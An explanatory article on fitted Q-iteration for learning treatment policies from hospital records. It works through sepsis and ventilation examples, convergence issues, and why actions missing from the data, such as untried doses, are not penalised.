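# Fitted Q-iteration in clinical decision support: why unseen actions go unpenalised and what that risks

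## Learning a treatment rule from patient records

Fitted Q-iteration is an algorithm that learns a decision rule from a fixed collection of past records. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and their long-term effects. In medicine, the records come from past patients and the decisions are about treatment, such as how much of a drug to give, when to change the dose, and when to stop. Nothing in the algorithm lowers the estimated value of a treatment that never appears in the records for a given kind of patient, so it can recommend that treatment based on a guess.

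### Predicting a risk and recommending a treatment

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care. It includes tools as simple as allergy warnings and reminders. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains which of these programs the agency regulates as medical devices. One program in its examples estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but leaves the clinician to decide what to do about that risk. Another recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

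*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), an enthusiastic survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes this as the difference between "what will happen" and "what should be done". Some programs that recommend treatments rely on prediction. As *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* explains, they forecast the patient's outcome after a treatment and use the forecasts to suggest the most promising option. The survey's claim that conventional predictive software cannot answer the second question is therefore too strong. Other programs learn to match the patient's features directly to a treatment, aiming for the highest total reward. Fitted Q-iteration combines elements of both approaches, since it forecasts a long-run reward for every available treatment and then picks the treatment with the highest forecast.

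The most important difference between predicting an outcome and recommending a treatment is that patient records can't always show whether a recommendation was right. A hospital can check a predicted heart attack against whether the patient had one. But if a program recommends a high dose and the patient received a low one, the record contains no outcome for the high dose.

### One patient, many decisions

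A patient in intensive care has sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage her organs, and her blood pressure is falling. Her clinicians can give intravenous fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), both, or neither. In a few hours they will have to choose again, using new measurements. Researchers have worked on this problem for years. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* describes the AI Clinician, which learned its doses of fluid and vasopressor from old intensive-care data, as an influential example.

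In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues used the records of 19,275 such patients to show how the clinical problem becomes a learning problem. The *state* is the description of the patient at the moment of decision, here 47 features, including demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, grouped into four-hour intervals. The *action* is the treatment given in that interval. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, the lowest being none, giving 25 possible actions. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows the action, using criteria the designers choose. A *transition* is one record of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

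All of this assumes that the state holds everything about the patient's past that bears on what happens next. That assumption is fragile, and a program's recommendations can depend heavily on how the patient's data are summarised. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the clusters as states, and learned a policy. They then repeated the process, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26 percent of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters the agreement fell to 14 percent.

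Each choice of dose can't be treated as a separate problem, because each dose changes the patient for whom clinicians must choose the next one. Fluid that helps this morning may collect in the tissues and contribute to organ failure later, and a rule based only on the next four hours would miss that harm. Effects also appear at different times. In *DeepEN*, a system that sets tube feeding for intensive-care patients, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) judge a feeding decision by blood glucose over the following 4 hours, phosphate between 8 and 16 hours afterwards, and sodium between 12 and 24 hours afterwards. By the time the later effects are measured, clinicians have made several more decisions.

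In the sepsis problem of Gottesman and colleagues, the reward is zero at every step until the last, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if she died. A stay can involve up to 20 decisions, and the final outcome does not reveal which dose helped. Designers could reward something quicker, such as a good blood pressure, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that such short-term goals may correlate only weakly with survival. Length of stay is a worse measure, because rewarding it can favour discharging patients too early, as Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Tan and colleagues compromise by giving 15 points for survival, taking away 15 for death, and adding smaller rewards for laboratory values along the way, scaled so that they do not outweigh survival. Glucose control is an easier case, since each change of insulin can be scored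 fairly soon from a new blood measurement.

### The value of an action

A program that is to choose well now needs a single number for everything that may follow from the choice. This number is the *Q-value*, the expected total future reward after taking a given action in a given state and following a stated policy afterwards. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a policy $\pi$,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_t+\gamma\, r_{t+1}+\gamma^{2} r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-t}\, r_T \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\; a_t=a\right]$$

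Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the stay, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all possible courses of the illness if the policy $\pi$ makes every choice after the first. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Gottesman and colleagues set $\gamma$ at 0.95, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. The average stay lasted 13 steps, and 21 percent of the patients died. The clinicians' treatment is therefore worth roughly $0.95^{13}\times(0.79\times100-0.21\times100)$, or 0.51 times 58, which is about 30. If every patient had survived a stay of that length, the figure would be about 51. These are values for a whole policy, averaged over patients. A Q-value has the same scale but fixes the first action, so we can compare the value of a high dose of vasopressor for this patient at this hour with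 the values of the other 24 options.

A Q-value depends on the policy followed after the action. A large dose may be safe if someone reassesses the patient in four hours but dangerous if nobody does. The Q-value also depends on the discount factor, which has no medically correct value. In *Insulin4RL*, a dataset of insulin treatment in intensive care, Frost and Harris (2026) train some models with a factor of 0.95 per decision and others with 0.999 per minute. Although 0.999 is close to 1, applying it every minute reduces the weight of a reward a full day later to about 24 percent.

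Fitted Q-iteration estimates Q-values, which patient records do not contain, by repeated regression on the recorded transitions.

### Learning without trying

Reinforcement learning is usually *online*: the program acts, observes the result, adjusts its estimates and acts again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this loop naturally corrects over-optimistic values. If the program has set the value of an action too high, it chooses that action, receives a poor reward, lowers the estimate and moves on to another action. It tests the most inflated estimates soonest because it chooses the actions with the highest estimated values.

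A robot can often learn by trial and error without doing much harm. Levine and colleagues describe one system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts and then improved considerably with further practice, during which the worst outcome was some dropped objects. A program that learned this way on a ward would have to give patients the wrong dose of vasopressor many times to find out that it was wrong, since one bad result might be chance. Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to treat patients with a partly trained policy, and Tan and colleagues call such exploration infeasible and unethical.

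The objection is to the risk, so experiments are possible in healthcare where the risk is low. Zhao cites programs that prompt people to exercise more and learn by randomising the prompts, because an unhelpful message does little damage. Where the risk is higher, clinicians cannot allow a policy to be learned by trial and error, but they can test a finished policy in a clinical trial if there is good reason to expect it to help.

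For drugs in intensive care, learning therefore has to be *offline*. The program must produce the best policy it can from a fixed set of past transitions, without trying new actions during training. To improve on past practice, the policy must sometimes depart from it, so Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened to this patient on a different dose. If the program's answer is too favourable, no later patient will correct it during training, and Levine and colleagues warn that such errors can accumulate as training goes on.

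### What hospital records contain

The *behaviour policy* is the policy behind the treatment choices in the records. In a hospital, no one wrote it down as a rule. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) identifies it with the patterns in how clinicians select treatments, and researchers estimate it by training a model to imitate the clinicians.

Frost and Harris did this for insulin, with 376,310 decisions in 12,209 patients. They measured how well their model distinguished occasions when clinicians took a certain action from those when they did not, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. The model scored 0.82 for leaving the infusion alone, about 0.9 for raising or lowering it, and 0.94 for stopping it. So clinicians mostly do similar things for similar patients, as one would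 hope of people with the same training and guidelines. This consistency makes it harder for a program to learn, because it can compare two doses only where similar patients received different ones, and good practice leaves few such cases. Some actions may not occur at all. Tan and colleagues defined 64 combinations of calories, protein and water, but their records contained only 51 of them. Researchers say an action has support when the records contain enough similar cases in which it was taken.

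The variation that does exist is also not random, because sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment. They also die more often. Gottesman and colleagues warn that if the state leaves out how sick a patient was, a program may estimate that treatment raises the risk of death even when it lowers it.

The timing of the records also causes problems. Nurses and doctors take measurements and change doses when they see a reason to, which is seldom every four hours. Many studies nevertheless cut the stay into equal windows and combine whatever falls inside each. Frost and Harris object that this produces a smoothed, fictional patient, and that a policy may do well on such data and badly at the bedside. Their dataset keeps the original times, but they still had to infer many of the decisions because records have no explicit entry for a choice to leave a drip unchanged. They assumed that clinicians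 made a decision at every blood glucose measurement and looked for a change in the insulin rate between 5 minutes before the measurement and 30 minutes after it.

Even a large set of records contains few patients who received any particular course of treatment. With 25 possible actions at each step, a 13-step stay allows more than a billion billion courses of treatment. Gottesman and colleagues set aside 3,855 patients and found that, on average, only 25 had received treatment that matched a learned policy at every step. The number rose only to 167 for a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action, which is as close to ordinary practice as a fixed rule can get. More patients match on a single decision than on a whole stay, but matches also become rarer as the description of the patient becomes more exact.

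### Why errors matter more here

An overdose of vasopressor or a missed hour of treatment may do damage that no later decision can undo, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book can recommend another the next day. Zhao therefore argues that the more immediate and irreversible a system's actions are, the more evidence should be demanded of it.

A clinician normally reviews the program's recommendation and can refuse it. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* warns firmly against treating decision support as an autonomous prescriber. The clinician's review is a real safeguard, but it is weakest when sepsis patients need it most. The FDA considers that in critical, time-sensitive decisions a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation independently. Zhao adds that users can come to rely on such software too readily or tire of its alerts, even when the underlying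 model is accurate.

Clinicians also cannot count on noticing a bad rule from its results. About a fifth of the sepsis patients in the data of Gottesman and colleagues died under ordinary care. Suppose a bad rule raised the death rate from 21 to 24 percent. The three extra deaths in every hundred patients would not look unusual, because all of those patients were gravely ill and might have died anyway. A trial would need about 3,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the rule harmed only one uncommon kind of patient, the overall death rate might hardly change.

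## How fitted Q-iteration estimates the value of a treatment

Each transition covers only a few hours, so fitted Q-iteration builds up its estimates of long-run reward one step at a time. It values a dose by adding the reward recorded after the dose to an estimate of how good the patient's next state is. These next-state estimates all start at zero, and the algorithm corrects them in repeated rounds.

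### The algorithm

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, set out the algorithm in the form researchers still treat as standard. The algorithm needs a set of transitions and a regression method, which can be any procedure that learns to predict a number from examples.

1. Set the Q-value of every action in every state to zero.
2. For each transition, take the highest Q-value in the next state according to the previous round, discount it, and add the recorded reward. This sum is the *Bellman target*.
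3. Fit a regression that predicts the targets from the state and the action. The fitted function supplies the new Q-values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of rounds, or until the Q-values stop changing much.
5. In each state, recommend the action with the highest Q-value. This rule is the *greedy policy*.

If transition $i$ consists of the state $s_i$, the action $a_i$, the reward $r_i$ and the next state $s'_i$, round $N$ with least-squares regression computes

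$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q_{N-1}(s'_i,a'),\qquad \hat Q_N=\arg\min_{f}\sum_i\bigl(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the Bellman target and $f$ ranges over the functions the regression method can produce. If the patient has died or gone home, no decision follows, so the target is the reward alone.

The regression uses the same states and actions in every round, and only the targets change. Two similar patients may respond differently to the same dose and so have different targets. Least-squares regression estimates the average target for such patients, which is the right quantity because a Q-value is an expected total.

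The maximum in step 2 allows the learned policy to differ from the clinicians'. Even if a patient's record shows a poor choice at the next decision, the target uses the value of the dose with the highest current estimate.

Each round extends the estimate one decision further ahead. In round one the old Q-values are all zero, so the regression estimates only the immediate reward. Round two adds the highest estimated reward available at the next decision. After round $N$, the Q-value estimates the highest expected total reward that a policy could achieve over $N$ steps.

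### Two rounds on a small example

Suppose a hospital has 220 transitions from patients in two states, low blood pressure and shock. Shock is the more dangerous state, in which the organs no longer get enough blood. The reward is −1 at death and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so a Q-value of −0.30 means a 30 percent chance of dying. Patients with low blood pressure can receive only dose 0 or dose 1 of a drug, and the two rounds below use only those doses in shock too. Every patient in shock either dies or recovers after one decision. Suppose also that the patients who received each dose were otherwise alike, so the comparison between doses is fair.

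| State | Dose | Patients | What happened | Q-value after round one | Q-value after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0 | 20 | 12 died, 8 recovered | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Shock | 1 | 100 | 30 died, 70 recovered | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Low blood pressure | 0 | 50 | 30 went into shock, 20 went home | 0 | −0.18 |
| Low blood pressure | 1 | 50 | 10 went into shock, 38 went home, 2 died | −0.04 | −0.10 |

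With so few states and doses, the regression only has to average the targets in each row. In round one, the targets are the rewards. For low blood pressure, dose 0 looks better because nobody died straight after it, while two of the 50 patients on dose 1 did, so the greedy policy would recommend dose 0.

Round two takes account of the patients who went into shock. The best Q-value in shock is now −0.30, from dose 1, so every transition from low blood pressure into shock has a target of −0.30 instead of 0. The new values in low blood pressure are

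$$\hat Q_2(\text{low},0)=\frac{30\times(-0.30)+20\times 0}{50}=-0.18$$

$$\hat Q_2(\text{low},1)=\frac{10\times(-0.30)+38\times 0+2\times(-1)}{50}=-0.10$$

The preferred dose switches from 0 to 1. Dose 1 carries a small immediate risk but keeps many more patients out of shock. A rule based only on the next step would leave out this benefit. A third round would change nothing, because no patient in this example faces more than two decisions.

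Taking the maximum also changes the estimated values. Of the 120 patients in shock, 42 (35 percent) died. If the targets had used that average, the values in low blood pressure would have been −0.21 and −0.11. They are −0.18 and −0.10 instead because taking the maximum amounts to assuming that everyone who goes into shock from now on will receive dose 1.

### How many rounds to run

With exact values and a discount factor below 1, there is a limit on how much a policy can lose by looking only $N$ steps ahead. Ernst and colleagues give it as

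$$\frac{2\gamma^{N}B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible reward in a single step. With the discount factor and rewards that Gottesman and colleagues used for sepsis, we would need just over 220 rounds to guarantee a loss of less than one point. That is far too cautious, since the formula allows for a large reward at every step forever. A sepsis stay involved at most 20 decisions, so 20 rounds of exact calculation would already take in the outcome of every stay.

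The formula leaves out regression errors, which more rounds will not necessarily remove. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) treats the error from stopping early separately from the error in the fitted values. In several of its examples, the number of rounds needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of transitions.

### Choosing the regression method

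Real patients have dozens of measurements, and few patients match on all of them, so a table of averages no longer works. The regression has to estimate a value for each patient from similar patients.

Ernst and colleagues favoured regression trees. A tree divides patients into groups with a series of questions, such as whether a measurement is below a certain level, and predicts the average target in each group. Single trees are unstable, so they averaged the predictions of 50 trees. In tree bagging, each tree uses a different random sample of the transitions. In their own method, extremely randomised trees (Extra-Trees), each tree uses all the transitions, but the algorithm chooses each question by drawing a few at random and keeping the best.

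They compared these methods on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, using the car's position and speed as the state. When they added ten meaningless variables to the state, tree bagging and Extra-Trees did almost as well as before, while a method that averaged the nearest neighbours got worse quickly. This matters for hospital data, where many recorded measurements may have little to do with the decision.

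A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. It is easy to inspect, but it misses any effect that its features cannot express, such as a dose that helps up to a point and then does harm. A neural network can represent such effects and can start each round from the previous round's weights. The deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to learn Q-values, calculates its targets from a second copy of the network that it holds fixed for a while. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) shows that a slightly simplified version of this method is fitted Q-iteration with a neural network. Each period with a fixed copy corresponds roughly to one round of regression.

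Designers must also decide whether to fit one model for all actions, with the dose as an input, or a separate model for each action. Each separate model learns only from records of its own dose, so a model for a rare dose has little data. A single model can also use records from neighbouring doses, which helps if the effect changes gradually with dose, but it will return a value even for a dose with no records. In the car problem, which had two actions and thousands of transitions for each, Ernst and colleagues found almost no difference between the two approaches.

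### When the Q-values settle

If the regression were perfect and the discount factor below 1, the Q-values would converge, because discounting shrinks any difference between two sets of Q-values before it reaches the next round's targets. With a discount factor of 0.95, the largest change in the Q-values would fall by at least 5 percent each round.

An imperfect regression can undo this by magnifying differences in the targets. Ernst and colleagues proved that the values converge if each prediction is a weighted average of the targets and the weights stay the same in every round. Nearest neighbours meet this condition, and so do trees if the algorithm grows them once and then updates only the averages in their groups. Tree bagging and Extra-Trees use the targets to choose their splits, so the groups can change in every round and the values may never settle completely. The values still cannot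 grow without limit, because each prediction is an average of targets.

The most accurate methods had no guarantee of convergence. After 1,000 simulated runs of the car, the policy from tree bagging scored 0.30 and the one from Extra-Trees 0.29, out of a best possible 0.36. Trees with completely random splits, which do converge, scored only 0.18. Once a method has converged, further rounds will not change its answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

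Other kinds of regression can fail much worse. When Ernst and colleagues fitted piecewise-linear functions on a grid, the Q-values grew to infinity for some grid sizes, including 12 by 12, but a 14 by 14 grid gave a good policy.

This can happen in a linear model that multiplies a severity score by a single coefficient. Suppose almost all the records show patients going from a score of 1 to a score of 2, with a reward of −0.1. The model's value for a score of 2 is always twice its value for a score of 1, so with a discount factor of 0.95, each round multiplies the old coefficient by about 1.9 and then adds the reward. The coefficient goes from −0.10 to −0.29 to −0.65 and keeps growing in magnitude. Enough records of what happened to patients after a score of 2 would stop the growth, because the model would have to fit those outcomes too.

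*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) gives the exact condition for linear models to converge. Each round multiplies the coefficients by a matrix that depends on the features of the current and next states. Under a mild condition on the features, the values converge from any starting point if and only if every eigenvalue of that matrix is smaller than 1 in size. In the example above, the matrix is the single number 1.9. The result applies to evaluating a fixed policy, without the maximum that fitted Q-iteration uses to find a better one.

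With the maximum, proofs of convergence usually rely on a stronger assumption called *Bellman completeness*. It requires that, for any Q-function the regression method can produce, the method can also exactly represent the average Bellman target across all states and actions. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*, point out that a more flexible regression method may be further from meeting this requirement, because each function it adds brings new targets that it must also represent. They prove convergence without the assumption for a modified algorithm, which replaces the maximum with a smoother formula and gives more weight to transitions that the learned policy would encounter often. The ordinary algorithm has no such guarantee, so we cannot assume that switching from a linear model to a large neural network will make the Q-values more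 stable.

### Why the method appealed

Fitted Q-iteration reuses every transition in each round, which is valuable when nobody can collect more. Ernst and colleagues compared it with Q-learning, an older algorithm that adjusts its estimates after one transition at a time. With the same 1,000 runs of the car and the same type of grid, fitted Q-iteration scored 0.21 at best and Q-learning 0.04. Even with 10,000 runs, Q-learning reached only 0.27, below the 0.30 that tree bagging achieved with 1,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Q-learning, which used each transition only once. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that it would have done better if it had stored the transitions and reused them several times.

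The algorithm also turns a difficult planning problem into a series of ordinary regressions, so a hospital's statisticians can use whichever regression method suits their data. They do not need equations for how the disease progresses, and the transitions can be in any order and come from different patients. Lin and colleagues extend the algorithm to decisions that consist of a whole function, such as a map of radiation intensity for a cancer patient.

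### First uses in medicine

An early medical test of fitted Q-iteration used only simulated patients. In *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006) looked for a schedule of structured treatment interruptions, in which patients alternate between taking antiretroviral drugs and stopping them. The breaks were meant to reduce side effects and help the immune system learn to control the virus. Every five days the policy chose whether to give each of two drugs, so there were four possible actions.

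Ernst and colleagues used a set of equations for HIV infection to simulate patients in groups of 30. The first group received drugs at random. Each later group followed the latest learned policy 85 percent of the time and received random treatment otherwise. After ten groups there were 300 patients and 60,000 transitions. The researchers then ran 400 rounds with Extra-Trees, so the policy accounted for effects up to 2,000 days ahead, although no patient's record covered more than 1,000. This is possible because the algorithm joins transitions from different patients. The final policy gave the two drugs on and off for about 380 days and then stopped both, and the simulated immune system kept the virus under control. The patient had less virus and more of the immune cells that HIV attacks than with continuous treatment.

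This was an easier problem than learning from hospital records. Nine of the ten groups tried the policy while it was still being developed, so the program was learning partly online. Every patient also followed the same equations, and the program could measure all six quantities in the model exactly. Ernst and colleagues expected trouble with real patients because they differ from one another and some of those quantities could not be measured in them.

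Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, used real intensive-care records to learn a policy for weaning patients, or taking them off a ventilator. If clinicians do this too early, they may have to put the breathing tube back in, while waiting too long raises the risk of pneumonia and other complications. Every ten minutes, the policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four sedation levels to give, so there were eight actions. The reward favoured stable vital signs and successful removal of the tube, and penalised time on the ventilator and reinsertion of the tube.

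The training data contained about 1.5 million transitions from 1,800 hospital admissions, with 32 features for each state. Q-learning had not clearly converged after going through all of them, whereas fitted Q-iteration settled after about 60 rounds with either Extra-Trees or a neural network. Prasad and colleagues state that the algorithm is guaranteed to converge with decision trees, but that is true only if the trees keep the same structure, and they rebuilt theirs in every round from a random tenth of the data. They stopped after 100 rounds. Each round extends the estimate by one ten-minute step, so it covers less than 17 hours, although every admission in the data involved more than 24 hours of ventilation.

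The choice of regression method made a large difference to the sedation recommendations. The policy from Extra-Trees agreed with the clinicians on sedation in 58 percent of transitions, and the one from the neural network in only 28 percent. Choosing at random among the four sedation levels would give 25 percent. On ventilation, both policies agreed with the clinicians in about 85 percent of transitions. The neural network ran about four times faster than Extra-Trees.

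Prasad and colleagues then compared the Extra-Trees policy with clinicians' choices in 664 other admissions. Where the choices had matched the policy throughout, no patient needed the tube again, and reinsertions became more common as the choices diverged. They concluded that the policy did better on average than clinical practice, but this result is weak evidence for that, because patients who are easy to wean may be the ones for whom any sensible rule agrees with the clinicians. They had also excluded everyone who died in hospital, reasoning that weaning had little to do with most of those deaths. As a result, the policy could not learn which choices tended to come before a death.

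They were more cautious about using the policy on a ward. Its recommendations changed considerably with the weights given to different parts of the reward, and they wanted a version that would report how uncertain each Q-value was. Their regressions gave a single number for each action, with no indication of how many similar patients it was based on.

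## What it means for an action to be unseen

A Q-value is only as good as the records of similar patients who received the same treatment. To count them, let $n_h(s,a)$ be the number of transitions in which the patient's state was within a distance $h$ of $s$ and clinicians chose action $a$. The action has *support* in that state if

$$n_h(s,a)=\#\{i:\ d(s_i,s)\le h,\ a_i=a\}\ \ge\ m$$

where $d$ measures how much two states differ and $m$ is the smallest number of cases we would accept as a basis for an estimate. If the count is zero, the action is *unseen* for this patient, however many other patients received it. The designer has to choose $d$, $h$ and $m$, and different choices can give different answers for the same patient.

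### Four kinds of gap

Some actions never appear in the records. In the small hospital example, clinicians could give dose 2 of the drug to a patient in shock, but none of the 220 transitions includes it.

Some actions appear in the data, but only for other kinds of patient. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, gives two examples. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke do not normally receive clot-dissolving drugs, and patients without a blockage in a large vessel do not normally have a clot removed mechanically. A registry could hold thousands of records of both treatments but no evidence of how they work in the patients who do not normally receive them.

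In hospital records, a treatment is commonly unseen only for certain kinds of patient, because clinicians choose treatments to suit the patient. A guideline that reserves a drug for one condition removes that drug from the records of everyone without the condition. Hospital-wide totals do not show these gaps. In *IntelliLung*, a project on mechanical ventilation, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a learned policy and the clinicians appeared to use similar volumes of air per breath overall. When they accounted for the patient and the other ventilator settings, many of the policy's choices were far from clinical practice.

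An action may also appear in the records of a few similar patients, but too few to trust. Suppose three patients like this one received a high dose and all survived. Even if the true death rate on that dose were 63 percent, all three would survive about one time in 20.

Each part of a treatment may appear in the data even when the combination does not. Yousuf and colleagues divided six ventilator settings into ranges that clinicians had defined, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. Only 1,870 of them, about 7 percent, occurred in the data, even though the dataset covered 1.25 million hours of ventilation, an average of 47 hours for every possible combination. Knowing the effect of each setting separately is not enough to predict the effect of an unseen combination. A patient may tolerate small breaths or a low concentration of oxygen, but Yousuf and colleagues warn that setting both too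 low could deprive the organs of oxygen.

### Which patients count as similar

Blood pressure, age and most laboratory values are continuous measurements, so no patient's state ever recurs exactly. If an action counted as seen only when taken in an identical state, every action would be unseen for every new patient. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, write that a finite sample of continuous data means there is "no data almost everywhere". Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, point out that collecting data on more patients does not remove this problem. Ring and Schomaker reduce the choice of similar patients to two questions: how close is close enough, and how much data is enough?

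Whether an action is unseen can depend entirely on how the patient is described. Suppose an 84-year-old woman from the small example is in shock and has kidney failure. For her case, we no longer assume that the patients on each dose were otherwise alike. Instead, we assume that 15 of the 120 patients in shock had kidney failure, that all 15 received dose 1, and that two of them were over 80.

| Patients we count as similar to her | Dose 0 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 |
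|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure or shock | 70 | 150 | 0 |
| Shock | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Shock with kidney failure | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Shock with kidney failure, over 80 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If we describe the patient only as being in shock, dose 0 seems to have 20 precedents and a Q-value of −0.60. But she also has kidney failure, and none of those 20 patients did, so the coarse description makes an unseen action look seen. A very detailed description has the opposite problem, because it leaves only two patients even for dose 1. Dose 2 looks unseen however we group the patients.

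In *Applications of machine learning in decision analysis for dose management for dofetilide*, a study of a drug for irregular heart rhythms, the table of Q-values had fewer zeros with four or six clusters than with eight, so it looked more complete. But the recommendations matched clinicians' decisions less often than with eight clusters, where agreement was 96.1 percent. Agreement with clinicians is an imperfect test, as the study notes, but the fuller table was clearly not a sign of a better model.

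Describing patients in finer detail quickly leaves few records that match each description. The sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues contained roughly 250,000 transitions. Dividing just ten of the 47 features into low, medium and high would give 59,049 possible groups, with an average of about four transitions per group to cover 25 actions.

### Ways to measure support

The simplest measure is a count of each action within each cluster of states, as in the table above. Clinicians can easily check such counts, but the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. A patient near a boundary may have more in common with patients on the other side of it than with most of her own cluster.

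A second approach is to model the clinicians' choices and estimate how likely they would be to choose each action for this patient. This avoids fixed clusters, but the result can depend on the model's settings. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 patients in one group received the treatment. A random forest, another method that averages trees, gave reasonable probabilities when each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten patients. With a minimum of five, it could return a probability of exactly zero.

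Choice probabilities also ignore how rare the patient is. If the records contain only one patient like her, and he received a high dose, a model may estimate that clinicians give such patients a high dose nearly every time. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, therefore estimate how common the state and the action are together:

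$$\hat\mu(s,a)=\hat\mu(s)\,\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)\ \ge\ b$$

Here $\hat\mu(s)$ is the estimated frequency of the state, $\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is the estimated probability that clinicians choose the action in that state, and $b$ is a threshold. For continuous measurements, $\hat\mu$ is a density, which is higher where records are more crowded. Densities are hard to estimate with dozens of features, and their values depend on the units of measurement, so no threshold has an obvious clinical meaning.

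We can also measure the distance from the patient to the nearest recorded cases with the same action, which some methods turn into a penalty. Ring and Schomaker's diagnostic uses a measure of this kind to summarise how much data lies near each patient and proposed dose. To calculate such a distance, we have to decide how to weigh different variables, such as how many points of blood pressure count as much as ten years of age.

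Distance alone does not show whether the recorded cases surround the patient or all lie to one side. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which analysed deaths from severe sepsis, describes how to check whether each treated patient falls within the range spanned by the untreated patients, taking all their measurements together, and vice versa. If so, an estimate can interpolate between known cases instead of extrapolating beyond them. Few datasets pass this check when they include many measurements.

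### Grouping the doses

Grouping doses can hide gaps, just as grouping patients can. In the ventilation data of Yousuf and colleagues, the highest range of breathing rates runs from 35 to 60 breaths a minute, so a record at 36 makes a rate of 58 appear to have been seen. In the small example, if we recorded only whether a patient received the drug, dose 2 would appear to share the 100 records of patients in shock who received dose 1.

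The program's user also has to turn a recommended range back into a setting. To measure how this affects support, Yousuf and colleagues started with a policy that chose *hybrid actions*, which combine an exact value for each continuous setting with a ventilation mode. They sorted the policy's choices into ranges, then converted the ranges back into exact values in four ways. They scored the results with a neural network trained to recognise which combinations of patient and settings were typical of the records, with higher scores for more typical choices.

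| How the exact setting was chosen | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Original policy, without ranges | −0.38 |
| Most common value in the range | −35.99 |
| Random value near the most common one | −262.21 |
| Average value in the range | −618.84 |
| Any value in the range, with equal probability | −2,452.91 |

The conversion alone moved a policy that had been close to clinical practice far from it. These scores probably exaggerate the medical difference. If clinicians usually choose round numbers, a model may treat 52 percent oxygen as very unusual even though it differs little from 50 percent. Clinicians would also use their judgement to pick a value within the range, as Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge. But if a program checks support only for the range, the specific setting the patient receives remains unchecked.

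### Positivity and coverage

Statisticians who estimate the effects of treatments call the corresponding condition *positivity*, or *overlap*. It requires that every kind of patient in the population has some chance of receiving each treatment:

$$\Pr(A=a\mid Z=z)\ \ge\ \varepsilon>0$$

where $A$ is the treatment and $Z$ contains the characteristics of the patient that we need to adjust for. Zivich and colleagues distinguish a *deterministic* violation, in which some patients cannot receive the treatment, from a *stochastic* one, in which they could have received it but nobody in the sample did. Ring and Schomaker argue that strictly deterministic violations are very rare, because patients sometimes receive even forbidden drugs by mistake.

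Intensive-care researchers often leave out the positivity condition. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time. They found no mention of positivity in 68 percent and a check for violations in only 25 percent. Studies that used reinforcement learning were more likely to omit the assumptions behind their causal claims.

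Learning theory uses the term *coverage* for a similar requirement that takes account of sequences of decisions. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the frequency of a state and action in the process that produced the records, and let $\nu(s,a)$ be their frequency under some other policy. *Uniform coverage* requires a finite number $C$ such that

$$\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C$$

for every state, every action and every policy that anyone could follow, including absurd ones. In the small example, clinicians gave dose 0 to one in six patients in shock. A policy that gave it to all of them would have a ratio of 6 there, if equally many patients went into shock. For dose 2 the ratio has no limit, unless clinicians do sometimes give it and the sample missed those cases.

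Clinical records fail this test because good clinicians avoid treatments they expect to do harm. The records would pass only if clinicians regularly gave every treatment to every kind of patient. Liu and colleagues note that choices with a poor prognosis may be very rare or absent for many conditions, which makes $C$ very large or infinite even when the records cover good policies well.

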